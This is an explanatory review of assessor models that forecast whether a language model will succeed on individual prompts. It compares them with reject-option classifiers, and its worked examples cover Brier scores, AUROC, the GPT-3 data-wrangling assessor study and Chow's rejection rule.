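# Assessor models that predict when a language model will fail, compared with reject options, routers, reward models and uncertainty estimates

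## Predicting failure one prompt at a time

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Developers and outside testers usually measure such a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it answers correctly. A user about to submit one prompt instead needs to know how likely the model is to succeed on that prompt. Several lines of research try to estimate this likelihood. One builds assessors, which are separate models trained on another model's test results. Related methods include classifiers that may decline to answer, routers that pick a model for each request, reward models that score answers, and uncertainty estimates drawn from the model itself.

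Some terms recur throughout. An instance is one input to a model, such as one prompt or one task to complete. The subject model is the model whose success or failure someone wants to predict. Its score on an instance, written v, is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The quantity to estimate is then

p(v = 1 | i, s),

the probability that model s succeeds on instance i. A benchmark average estimates something coarser, the probability of success for model s over whatever instances the benchmark's makers collected. The two numbers agree only where the model's chances are the same on every instance, and often they are not. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-ceiling accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with the errors concentrated in items that called for Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability in the light of new evidence) or touched on science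 that is still changing. A genetic counsellor with a question about inherited risk learns little from the overall figure. Many uses have no benchmark at all. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails.

Predicting whether a system will succeed requires less than predicting its answer. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car. Nobody can forecast every turn and braking point of a journey, but a passenger only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely. Failure can still be hard to predict when the model is simple. A program that sends every complaint to the same department is easy to explain, but predicting which complaints it will misdirect requires working out the right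 department for each one, which is the original sorting problem.

### Ten prompts and two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten prompts, five asking for a translation and five asking for the product of two long numbers. Model A gets 7 right, and nothing about the prompts distinguishes the 3 it gets wrong. Model B gets only 5 right, but all its failures are on the multiplication prompts.

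The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (forecast − v)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. For Model A, the forecaster has no reason to treat one prompt differently from another, so it gives all ten the same forecast, f. The score is 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is smallest at f = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Forecasting certain success every time would give 0.30. For Model B, a forecaster who can tell translation from multiplication might forecast 0.9 for the translations and 0.1 for the multiplications. Every forecast is then off by 0.1, so the Brier score is 0.01.

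Model A is more accurate, but Model B's greater predictability helps a user who can reject prompts. A user who accepts only translations for Model B keeps half of the prompts and gets no errors. With Model A, the user has no basis for choosing, so about three in ten prompts will be answered wrongly whichever ones the user keeps. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of language model and assessor, makes the same comparison with less extreme numbers. One system has an accuracy of 0.66, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. The other has an accuracy of only 0.5, but its assessor has a better Brier score, 0.029. At low error tolerances the less accurate system does better, because its assessor can approve more prompts.

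Predictability alone is a poor goal, though. A Model C that gets all ten prompts wrong is worthless, yet forecasting failure every time gives it a Brier score of 0, better than the 0.21 for Model A and 0.01 for Model B above. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for a validity envelope, the largest part of the range of instances on which expected performance is at least ω and forecasting loss is at most σ. With ω = 0.9 and σ = 0.01, Model B's envelope is the five translations. Model A has no envelope because no forecast for it rises above 0.7, and Model C has none because it gets every prompt wrong.

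### What the measures measure

The Brier score mixes two virtues that are worth separating. Group the instances by the forecast they received. If a group has forecast f and the model in fact succeeded on a share o of it, the mean squared error within the group is

(f − o)² + o(1 − o).

The term on the left, averaged over all instances, is the calibration part of the score. It is zero when forecasts match observed frequencies, so that, for example, prompts with a forecast of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. The term on the right is the refinement part, which is small when the forecasts sort instances into groups that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Model A's 0.21 is all refinement, because the forecast of 0.7 is exactly calibrated but does not separate successes from failures. Model B's 0.01 is all calibration, because the forecasts were slightly too cautious for groups that always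 succeeded or always failed.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only sorting, which researchers call discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. If the forecaster had given Model B's translations 0.51 and its products 0.49, the AUROC would still be 1, but the Brier score would rise from 0.01 to 0.24. A user who wants to act only above a 90% chance of success would then accept nothing.

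The Brier score has a different weakness, which is that its scale depends on how often the model succeeds. Anyone who knows a model's average accuracy q can forecast q every time and score q(1 − q). For a model that is right 99% of the time this comes to 0.0099, a hair better than the score for Model B, and the forecaster has not looked at a single prompt. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with the constant forecast. In its simplest form it is 1 − BS/[q(1 − q)], which gives 0 for matching the constant forecast, 1 for perfection and a negative value for doing worse than the average would. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a variant due to the statistician Robert Winkler. For an average accuracy c and a forecast a, each instance contributes

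[(1 − c)² − (1 − a)²]/D after a success, and [c² − a²]/D after a failure,

where D is c² if the forecast is at or below the average and (1 − c)² if it is above. For the two models here both versions give the same result.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Forecasts | 0.7 throughout | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 throughout |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Calibration part | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
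| Refinement part | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.96 | undefined |

AUROC and the skill score are undefined for Model C. AUROC compares the ranking of successes and failures, and Model C has no successes. The skill score measures improvement over a constant forecast, which already has no error for this model. This is useful because it keeps a model that always fails from ranking first.

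### Randomness and missing information

Model A's failures have no pattern in the example above, but a real forecaster can only know that nobody has found one. The model might succeed with probability 0.7 on every prompt, like a biased coin. The uncertainty would then be aleatoric, meaning that no further information could remove it, and the best expected Brier score any method could achieve would be 0.21. Or the model might always succeed on seven of the prompts and always fail on the other three, for a reason nobody has noticed. In that case the uncertainty would be epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a better description of the prompts could reduce the score to zero.

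Telling these cases apart requires running the ten prompts repeatedly. On each prompt, the coin succeeds about seven times in ten, while the model with a hidden rule gets the same result every time. Language models often vary between runs. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times and found several that were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. A predictor that receives only the prompt and the model's name cannot predict which of these results a given run will produce.

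Zhou and colleagues turn this into a definition. They consider a distribution E of instances i, systems s and users u, a scoring rule S such as the Brier score, and a family F of predictors that share some limit b on cost or complexity. The unpredictability of the system is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

Q(p, E, F) = min over p̂ in F of the expected value of S(p̂(v | i, s, u), v).

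The scoring rule has to be strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss both qualify.

Unpredictability in this sense depends on both the system and the family of predictors. If the family contains only constant forecasts, Model B's unpredictability is 0.25 and Model A's is 0.21. If it also contains rules that distinguish translation from multiplication, Model B's drops to 0, with forecasts of exactly 1 and 0, while Model A's stays at 0.21. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a logistic curve on a single feature predicts either of them well. Two more need both features. The remaining two can't be predicted well by any simple function of winding and fog.

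So when a predictor does badly in an experiment, the result alone doesn't show why. The predictor's loss on new instances is, up to sampling error, an upper bound on the lowest loss its family could achieve, and a richer family or a better feature might do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that uncertainty that at first looks aleatoric can become epistemic once somebody discovers the pattern.

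### How well people predict failure

People make such forecasts whenever they decide what to ask a chatbot, and the experiments suggest they do it badly. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. A problem's difficulty for the adults, measured as the share who got it wrong, had practically no relation to ChatGPT's success (R² = 0.002). When 911 participants forecast ChatGPT's results, they still relied on human difficulty. Their forecasts fell by 0.32 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, about half the 0.65-point fall among participants forecasting another person's results.

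Zhou and colleagues put the average Brier score of the participants in this research at about 0.25, against 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Answering "50%" every time also scores 0.25. On those figures, the participants would have scored better by giving ChatGPT's average of 82% for every problem, which scores 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15.

Practice helped only partly. In a later experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux let participants assign 60 problems to a human or an AI and showed them the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The sensible policy was to give the AI only the hard problems, but 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. That share was 15% in a group that saw the AI presented as a black box, without its name or chatty manner.

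To study how seeing one answer changes people's expectations about another, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such responses over 79 tasks. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the revisions, and used its output to estimate human beliefs about eight models. For a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a weighted accuracy of 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, behind Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, at 0.392. The gaps at 99% confidence are tiny and rest on estimated beliefs over 500 sampled pairs of questions. They are decent evidence that a more capable model gives a cautious user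 no advantage, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

The same paper gives an example of how this happens. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who watches the more capable model may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and will then run into more errors than a user of the arithmetic-only model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI (2023)* found, in another setting, that people also assumed an AI agent's different abilities rise and fall together, and kept assuming it after seeing evidence to the contrary.

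How hard people find a question can sometimes help predict whether a model will fail on it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found across several model families that questions people find easy are also easier for the models. Dreyfuss and Raux had tested one model on one school subject, which may explain why their result differed. But the larger and more heavily tuned models in the 2024 study still had no range of easy questions that a user could treat as safe, and according to *Predictable artificial intelligence*, the people in that study made poor use of difficulty when they tried to spot and reject errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a public quiz by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people barely beat random guessing when predicting what GPT-4 could do. These results all concern models from 2024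 or earlier, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's habits to change with experience.

### Where the approaches part

Automatic predictors differ in the information they use. Some use only the prompt, or the prompt and a description of the subject model. Others use the subject model's internal activations or its finished answer.

An anticipative predictor forecasts failure before the subject model has produced an answer, while a reactive one takes the answer as an input and so has to run afterwards. Zhou and colleagues observe that judging a finished output is easier, especially where safety is at stake. But this requires running the subject model first, and if that model is an agent acting for a user, a forecast made after it acts is too late to prevent the action.

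Predictors also differ in what they learn from. Some use the subject model's own results on earlier instances, and others use the pooled results of many models. Some learn from human judgments of answers instead, and some are not trained on any results.

Finally, predictors differ in their output. A predictor may estimate p(v = 1 | i, s) and leave the user to set a threshold, or it may give a decision, such as whether to answer or which model to call. The same estimate can serve a hospital that needs a threshold of 99% and a student who is content with 70%. A decision has a threshold built in, so a user with different stakes has to find out what it is.

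## Assessors: an external model trained on test results

A benchmark run records a result for every question, and the published average discards nearly all of that detail. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed keeping the individual results and training a second model on them. They called this second model an assessor and wrote it as

R̂(r | π, μ),

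a conditional probability estimator. Given a system with profile π and a problem in situation μ, it returns the probability of each result r. In the notation used so far, μ is the instance i and r is the score v. The profile π takes the place of the subject model s, but it is only a description of that model, such as its architecture, its settings or the conditions under which it runs. Someone can therefore enter a profile that nobody has tested, say a model size midway between two known ones, and still get a forecast. Nothing guarantees that the forecast is good.

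The title alludes to the well-known mistake of training a model on its own test questions, which makes the test worthless because the model can score well by remembering the answers. An assessor can train on test results because the subject model is never trained on them. The assessor must then be tested on instances held back from its own training. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor.

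*Assessor Feedback Mechanism for Machine Learning Model* (Paul, 2024) lists five properties that the proposal requires of an assessor. It must be anticipatory, which makes it possible to skip runs that would fail, and autonomous, meaning a separate model with no access to the subject's internal workings. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) points out that outside auditors can therefore develop assessors, including for datasets other than those the developer trained on. An external model can also predict quantities that the subject doesn't estimate. For example, a language model may have well-calibrated probabilities for its next word but no estimate of how toxic the finished text will be.

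An assessor must also be granular, making a separate forecast for each instance. Paul's fourth property, behavioural, means that the forecasts account for traits that emerge in deployed systems. In practice, the assessor learns from systems' test results, so it can detect a weakness that no designer intended. The fifth, distributional, means that the forecasts draw on a population of systems. If fifty models have failed on dates written in an unusual order, an assessor can predict that the fifty-first will fail on them too, with little evidence from that model.

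Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original proposal, describe assessors in much the same way. They say the training data comes from many instances and "potentially" many subjects, so an assessor for a single model also qualifies. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) notes that each new model has to answer a large set of test questions before anyone can train an assessor for it, so single-model assessors take a lot of work to keep up.

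### How to build one

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believed was the first assessor for language models. They studied data wrangling, which means converting inconsistent entries, such as dates typed in different ways, into a standard format.

The first step is to collect evaluation records, each consisting of a system, an instance and a score. Zhou and colleagues took theirs from two earlier evaluations on a repository of 119 tasks covering dates, emails, free text, names, phone numbers, times and units. One evaluation supplied about 146,000 records for four versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The other supplied about 86,000 records for 22 of Google's BIG-G models, with between 2 million and 128 billion parameters. Some prompts contained no worked examples, known as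 shots, while others contained up to ten for GPT-3 and up to three for BIG-G. The score was 1 if the model's output matched the target exactly and 0 otherwise. All the models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so chance variation between runs should have played little part.

Next, the builder describes systems and instances by features. Zhou and colleagues required that these features be available without running the subject model. Their system features were an identifier, the model family, the number of parameters, and whether the model was dense or sparse (a sparse model uses only some of its parameters at a time). For the instances, they wrote pattern-matching rules that check 54 yes-or-no properties of a string, such as whether it contains an @ sign or starts with a digit. The rules apply to every string in the prompt. A prompt with two worked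 examples has two inputs, two outputs and the question itself, which makes 5 × 54 = 270 features. These properties are suited to little besides spreadsheet entries. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of anticipating performance on novel tasks.

The builder then divides the records into a training set and a test set. All records of one instance must go in the same set, whichever model produced them and however many shots the prompt had. If the builder instead shuffled the records and put 70% of them in the training set, an instance that 26 models had attempted would almost certainly have some of its results there. The assessor could then predict the remaining results by memorizing that most models failed on that instance, which it couldn't do for a user's new prompt. Zhou and colleagues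 kept each instance's records together and ended up with 194,000 training records and 38,000 test records.

Almost any method that outputs a probability can serve as the assessor. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the records. Theirs had 100 trees of about 20,000 nodes each, so one forecast takes roughly 1,400 comparisons. This is far less computation than running a prompt through the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

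The last step is recalibration. A method such as isotonic regression uses held-out data to fit a rising step function from forecasts to observed success rates. If the language model succeeds on only half the prompts with a forecast of 0.6, the method replaces 0.6 with 0.5. The order of the forecasts stays the same, apart from new ties. Zhou and colleagues recommend this step but did not apply it to the results they report.

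### The data-wrangling results

GPT-3 assigns a probability to its own output, which can serve as a measure of confidence and was therefore a natural comparison. The BIG-G logs did not contain such probabilities.

| GPT-3 version | Accuracy | AUROC, assessor | AUROC, GPT-3's confidence | Brier score, assessor | Brier score, GPT-3's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, 350 million | 0.524 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
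| Babbage, 1.3 billion | 0.580 | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| Curie, 6.7 billion | 0.625 | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| Davinci, 175 billion | 0.689 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| All four pooled | 0.604 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.135 | 0.110 |

GPT-3's own confidence was better than the assessor's predictions on every row, though the assessor came close without running GPT-3. The gap in AUROC widened with model size, from 0.007 for Ada to 0.027 for Davinci. The larger versions' confidence ranked their successes and failures better, while the assessor's ranking hardly changed from Babbage upwards.

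Most of the gap in pooled Brier score between the assessor and GPT-3 comes from calibration. The assessor's 0.135 is made up of 0.024 for calibration and 0.111 for refinement, while GPT-3's 0.110 is made up of 0.005 and 0.105. Perfect recalibration would lower the assessor's score to 0.111, nearly the same as GPT-3's current score, but it could also lower GPT-3's to 0.105.

For the BIG-G models, the pooled AUROC was 0.894 for the sparse family and 0.884 for the dense one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be more predictable, or that the assessor focused more on GPT-3 because it had more data on it. The calibration part of the Brier score was 0.015 for the dense BIG-G models together and 0.012 for the sparse ones, but between 0.044 and 0.073 for each individual model with 125 million parameters or more. Some of this difference is probably noise from smaller samples, but pooling can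 also hide poor calibration, because forecasts that are too high for one model cancel forecasts that are too low for another. Anyone who runs a single model should therefore check the assessor's calibration on that model alone.

To find out which features mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained more assessors with some features left out. Assessors given either the system's identifier or its number of parameters reached an AUROC between 0.909 and 0.917. Without either, the AUROC fell to between 0.865 and 0.869, and the Brier score rose from about 0.13 to about 0.17. Most of the ability to rank therefore came from the prompt, which fits the researchers' guess that different models tend to solve the same instances. The system's family and whether it was dense or sparse added little.

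Part of that ability may have come from counting the worked examples in each prompt, which the assessor could do from the number of strings. GPT-3 did far better with more examples, and an earlier test of Davinci had found 56% accuracy with one example, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten. A forecaster that only counted examples would therefore rank many successes above failures, without any information about which dates or names were hard. The high AUROC is good evidence that a model needing little compute can predict these outcomes, but weaker evidence that it had learned what makes one entry harder than another.

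### Rejecting prompts at a 1% threshold

Zhou and colleagues then withheld a prompt from GPT-3 if the assessor gave it less than a 1% chance of success.

| | GPT-3 failed | GPT-3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 |

Without the assessor, GPT-3's accuracy on these prompts is 13,707 out of 24,825, or 55.2%. On the accepted prompts it is 13,481 out of 19,485, or 69.2%. The rule removed 46% of the failures and about a fifth of the calls. The four cells sum to 24,825, although the paper's text gives 24,604 test instances, but the difference is too small to affect these results. Pacchiardi and colleagues later summarised the study as almost halving both errors and computational costs, which is right for the errors but overstates the computational savings.

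The assessor's lowest forecasts were too low by a factor of more than four, although the paper calls its predictions well calibrated. The forecasts implied that at most 53 of the 5,340 rejected prompts (under 1%) would have succeeded, but the actual number was 226 (4.2%).

This kind of error can turn a saving into a loss. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user only the price of the call. Calling GPT-3 is then worthwhile whenever the probability of success times the value of a correct answer exceeds that price, so a 1% threshold suits a user who values a correct answer at 100 calls. By rejecting prompts, this user saves the price of 5,340 calls but loses 226 correct answers, which are worth 22,600 calls. The rejections would have been worthwhile only if a correct answer were worth less than about 24 calls. Recalibration would raise these forecasts to about 4% on average, and the same user would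 then reject far fewer prompts.

The study's models are several generations old, and its test instances came from the same collection of tasks as its training instances. In 2024, Wout Schellaert, one of the original proposers of assessors, and others extended the approach to more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who include Schellaert, report that the assessor's forecasts there were better than the subject models' own confidence and held up across model sizes. On data wrangling, GPT-3's own confidence had done better than the assessor, so neither result settles how the two compare in general.

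Better subject models also make an assessor harder to train, because they leave fewer failures to learn from. A model that is right 99% of the time produces only 100 failures in 10,000 tests. Paul saw this with small neural networks that predicted how many comments a blog post would get. The assessor predicted the worst network's performance much better than the best network's. Paul also used the errors the assessor predicted to correct the networks' outputs. On regression tasks, where the output is a number, this improved the worst networks but not the best.

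### Which loss to train on

An exact match scores 0 or 1, and rescaling the score makes no real difference because it still has only two values. With graded scores, the builder can choose which measure of error the assessor predicts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates how much energy a household will use each day. The operator wants to advise customers only when the squared error is likely to be small. The builder can train the assessor to predict the squared error directly, called the target loss, or to predict some other measure of error, called a proxy loss, and convert the forecasts afterwards.

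They compared three ways of scoring an error e, the difference between the subject's estimate and the true value:

- the absolute error, |e|
- the squared error, e²
- the logistic error, 2/(1 + exp(−B|e|)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / (mean of |e|).

The constant B sets the logistic error to 0.5 when the subject's error is of average size. An error twice the average gives 0.8, and one ten times the average gives almost exactly 1. Under the squared error, the same two errors count 4 times and 100 times as much as an average error. The logistic error therefore keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the assessor's training.

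Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used ten regression and ten binary classification datasets, all tabular. For each dataset, they trained 255 subject models of five tree-based types and split the results by instance. They then trained one assessor on the target loss and one on the proxy, and checked how well each ranked new instances by the target loss. Each proxy's score was the number of datasets on which it did significantly better than the target, minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

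The logistic error was the best proxy. With XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, as the assessor, it scored +3 out of a possible +10 when the target was the absolute error and +8 when the target was the squared error. The paper's explanation is that squaring counts outliers twice, because an outlier's squared error is already large and the assessor is then penalized heavily for mispredicting it. Many of these outliers are due to chance, so the assessor can learn little from them.

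Signed errors were poor proxies for unsigned ones, even though they also record whether the subject's prediction was too high or too low. The signed squared error, for example, scored −9 as a proxy for the plain squared error. If a group of similar instances has equal numbers of +10 and −10 errors, the average signed error is 0, and an assessor that predicts this average will treat the group as safe.

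In the two-class problems, the scores depended on r, the probability that the subject gave to the correct class. The quadratic score was 1 − 2(1 − r)², a rescaled Brier score. When this was the target, training on the logarithmic score, ln r, worked better than training directly on the target for 8 of the 10 datasets. The same was true for 9 of the 10 when the target was the spherical score, another standard measure.

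These results concern ranking only. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judged the assessors by Spearman's correlation, which compares orderings, and converting an absolute error to a squared one leaves the ordering unchanged. The size of the converted forecast can still be wrong. If an instance has an error of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average absolute error is 5, which converts to 25, but the average squared error is 50. This doesn't matter to an operator who only wants the safest tenth of households, but one with a fixed limit on the squared error has to recalibrate first. None of the subjects were language models, and the researchers left generative tasks to later work, so the logarithmic and logistic proxies are worth trying for graded scores on text but unproven.

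### Whether an assessor may look inside the subject

Researchers agree that an assessor learns from test results and makes its predictions without using the subject's answer, but they disagree about whether it may use the subject's activations. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes a prompt.

On Paul's reading, an assessor may not use the subject model's internal workings, because an autonomous model has no access to them. Paul therefore does not count several related methods as assessors, including one that estimates the probability of the true class with the help of the predictor itself and another that builds a measure of each instance's difficulty into the predictor's training. The condition in *Reject Before You Run* also rules out using activations, since they do not exist until someone runs the model on the prompt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues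 are a little less strict. They call the assessor standalone in one place and "ideally independent" in another, and they say only that it can work without the subject's output or the ability to run the subject, not that it must.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set a different limit on what an assessor may use. In PredictaBoard, it must not rely on the subject's outputs, but it may use the activations that the prompt produces. Their reasons for excluding outputs include that an assessor cannot be swayed by a persuasive answer it never reads, and that no computation is wasted on generating answers that will predictably fail. Both reasons count less against activations, because processing a prompt usually takes much less computation than writing a long answer. The benchmark's baseline assessors nevertheless don't use activations, so that they work with any architecture. The rule against outputs is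 also somewhat unclear, because Pacchiardi and colleagues say that PredictaBoard can evaluate uncertainty methods too, and some of those sample several answers from the model.

The meaning of "anticipative" also depends on the definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word only for forecasts made before the subject has seen the instance. If it covers every forecast made before the subject has answered, a classifier that reads the subject's activations is also anticipative. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty in *Predictable artificial intelligence* by sorting predictors into human, self-estimating and external ones.

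The strict definition has practical advantages. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can save its prompts and results but usually cannot see the activations, so it can only use an external assessor. Pooling data from different models is also easier, because a description of a prompt is the same for every model, while activations differ in size and meaning. An auditor may also not want to depend on signals that the audited system computes.

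None of this shows that external assessors forecast better. The strict definition excludes activations before anyone has measured how much they help, and a developer with full access to a model has little reason to give up a useful signal just to meet that definition. The useful comparison for such a developer is between two predictors trained on the same test results, one that uses only the prompt and one that also uses the activations.

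## Classifiers that may decline to answer

The idea of a machine that withholds doubtful answers is much older than assessor models. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Researchers now call this classification with a reject option, in which a predictor produces the answers and a rejector decides which instances to reject.

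An assessor combined with a threshold does the same job as a rejector, and Pacchiardi and colleagues remark in a footnote that assessors are also known as rejectors. If assessors differ from rejectors, the difference must lie in the timing of the forecast, the data behind it, or the way it becomes a decision.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs e, a rejection costs r, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model succeeds with probability p, using its answer costs (1 − p)e on average. Rejecting is cheaper when

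(1 − p)e > r, that is, when 1 − p > r/e.

Chow's rule is to reject an answer when its probability of failure exceeds r/e, where r is the loss from a rejection and e is the loss from a mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest on the subject. Suppose an office clerk needs two minutes to answer a rejected question by hand and ten minutes to correct a mistake. Then r = 2 and e = 10, so the office should reject an answer whenever its probability of failure exceeds 0.2, and use it only if p, the probability that it is correct, is at least 0.8. If answering a rejected question took as long as correcting a mistake, the office would never reject anything.

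Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The data-wrangling assessor's estimates were inaccurate, with its lowest forecasts far too low.

A uniform error is easy to correct by recalibrating or moving the threshold. But if a forecast of 0.8 corresponds to an actual rate of 0.9 for translations and 0.7 for arithmetic, no single threshold can accept these translations and reject the arithmetic. The 2000 paper therefore proposes a separate threshold for each class. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe both this remedy and calibrating the scores so that one threshold works everywhere. When the probabilities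 are only estimates, they prefer to choose the threshold from the rates of right and wrong decisions observed at each setting, rather than compute it from the costs alone.

### Rejecting before or after the run

Chow's rule leaves out the cost of running the predictor, because a reactive rejector can't save it. An anticipative rejector can. If a run costs k, running the model and using its answer is worthwhile only when

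(1 − p)e + k < r, that is, when p > 1 − (r − k)/e.

With k = 0.5 in the office example, the threshold is 0.85 before the model runs. Once the answer exists, the office has spent the 0.5 whatever it does next, so the threshold falls back to 0.80. For a prompt with p = 0.82, the office does better to reject before running the model, because the expected cost of running it is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, compared with 2 for a rejection. If the model has already answered, the office does better to use the answer, because the expected cost of doing so is 1.8.

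The threshold of 0.85 assumes that nobody checks the answer. If a reactive check follows, a run is worth more, because the office can still discard a bad answer. Take a perfect and free check. A failed run then costs k + r instead of k + e, and running the model pays when

k + (1 − p)r < r, that is, when p > k/r.

This puts the threshold at 0.25. A real check makes mistakes, so the best threshold will usually lie between 0.25 and 0.85. An office with a good check therefore needs an assessor mainly to screen out hopeless prompts. But if runs are expensive enough to raise k to 1.5, as they might be for an agent that works for an hour, the two thresholds become 0.75 and 0.95. Even with a perfect check, the office should then turn away prompts with a 70% chance of success.

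### Where the assessor fits

Hendrickx and colleagues classify rejectors by the information that passes between predictor and rejector at prediction time. A separated rejector receives nothing from the predictor and filters inputs before they reach it. A dependent rejector uses something the predictor has computed, such as its answer or its confidence. An integrated design merges the two into a single model that either answers or rejects. One example is a classifier with two boundaries that rejects inputs that fall between them.

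The survey also distinguishes two reasons to reject. In ambiguity rejection, the instance lies in a region where the predictor hasn't captured the right relationship, either because the outcome is partly random or because the predictor is too simple. In novelty rejection, the instance is too unlike the training data. Most separated rejectors handle only novelty, because they learn what the training data looks like and reject anything far from it, without learning where the predictor goes wrong.

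Pacchiardi and colleagues describe separated rejectors as trained without the predictor, and argue that assessors can be more powerful because they learn from the subject model's observed scores. Their description fits most separated rejectors, but the survey's definition concerns only prediction time. The survey includes a counterexample, a 2020 system by Asif and Minhas that trains two neural networks together. Its rejector works alone at prediction time, but it has learned to recognise instances similar to those the predictor got wrong.

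| Method | Input at prediction time | Architecture | Learns from the predictor's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty filter | instance | separated | no |
| External assessor | instance | separated | yes |
| Assessor that uses activations | instance and activations | dependent | yes |
| Threshold on the predictor's confidence | confidence | dependent | only in setting the threshold |
| Classifier with two boundaries | instance | integrated | yes, while it learns to answer |

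An external assessor with a threshold is therefore a separated rejector that learns from mistakes. Hendrickx and colleagues found only a few separated rejectors for ambiguity, and they suggest this is because such a rejector would have to replicate the predictor's behaviour without access to it. This slightly overstates the difficulty for an assessor, which only has to predict whether the model will succeed, not what it will answer. Large collections of test results also make the task more practical than it was for most earlier classifiers.

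### Learning to reject when the predictor is fixed

In this literature, a dependent rejector is the most similar to an assessor. In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023) worked on decontextualization, which means editing a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. A sentence can have many acceptable rewrites, so comparing an output with one reference answer doesn't show whether it is right. The researchers therefore judged 2,000 outputs from an already trained language model by hand and found about 89% acceptable. They then trained a second language model on these judgments, with both the original text and the output as its input.

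In their set-up, an accepted error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The best rule accepts an output when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c, which is Chow's rule with e = 1 and r = c. One way to apply it is to train a classifier to estimate the probability and then set a threshold. Mohri and colleagues instead built the threshold into the training. Their rejector produces a number z and accepts when z is positive. Counting the costs directly gives a function that is too hard to minimise, so they trained on a smooth upper bound:

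exp[α(z − a)/2] + c·exp(−βz),

where a is 1 for an acceptable output and −1 for a bad one. The term on the left grows as z rises, and much faster when the output is bad, so it penalises acceptance. The term on the right penalises rejection. The constants have to satisfy

2βc/α = c·exp(α/2) + (1 − c)·exp(−α/2).

Under this condition, if an output has probability η of being right, the average loss is smallest at a positive z exactly when η exceeds the correct threshold, 1 − c.

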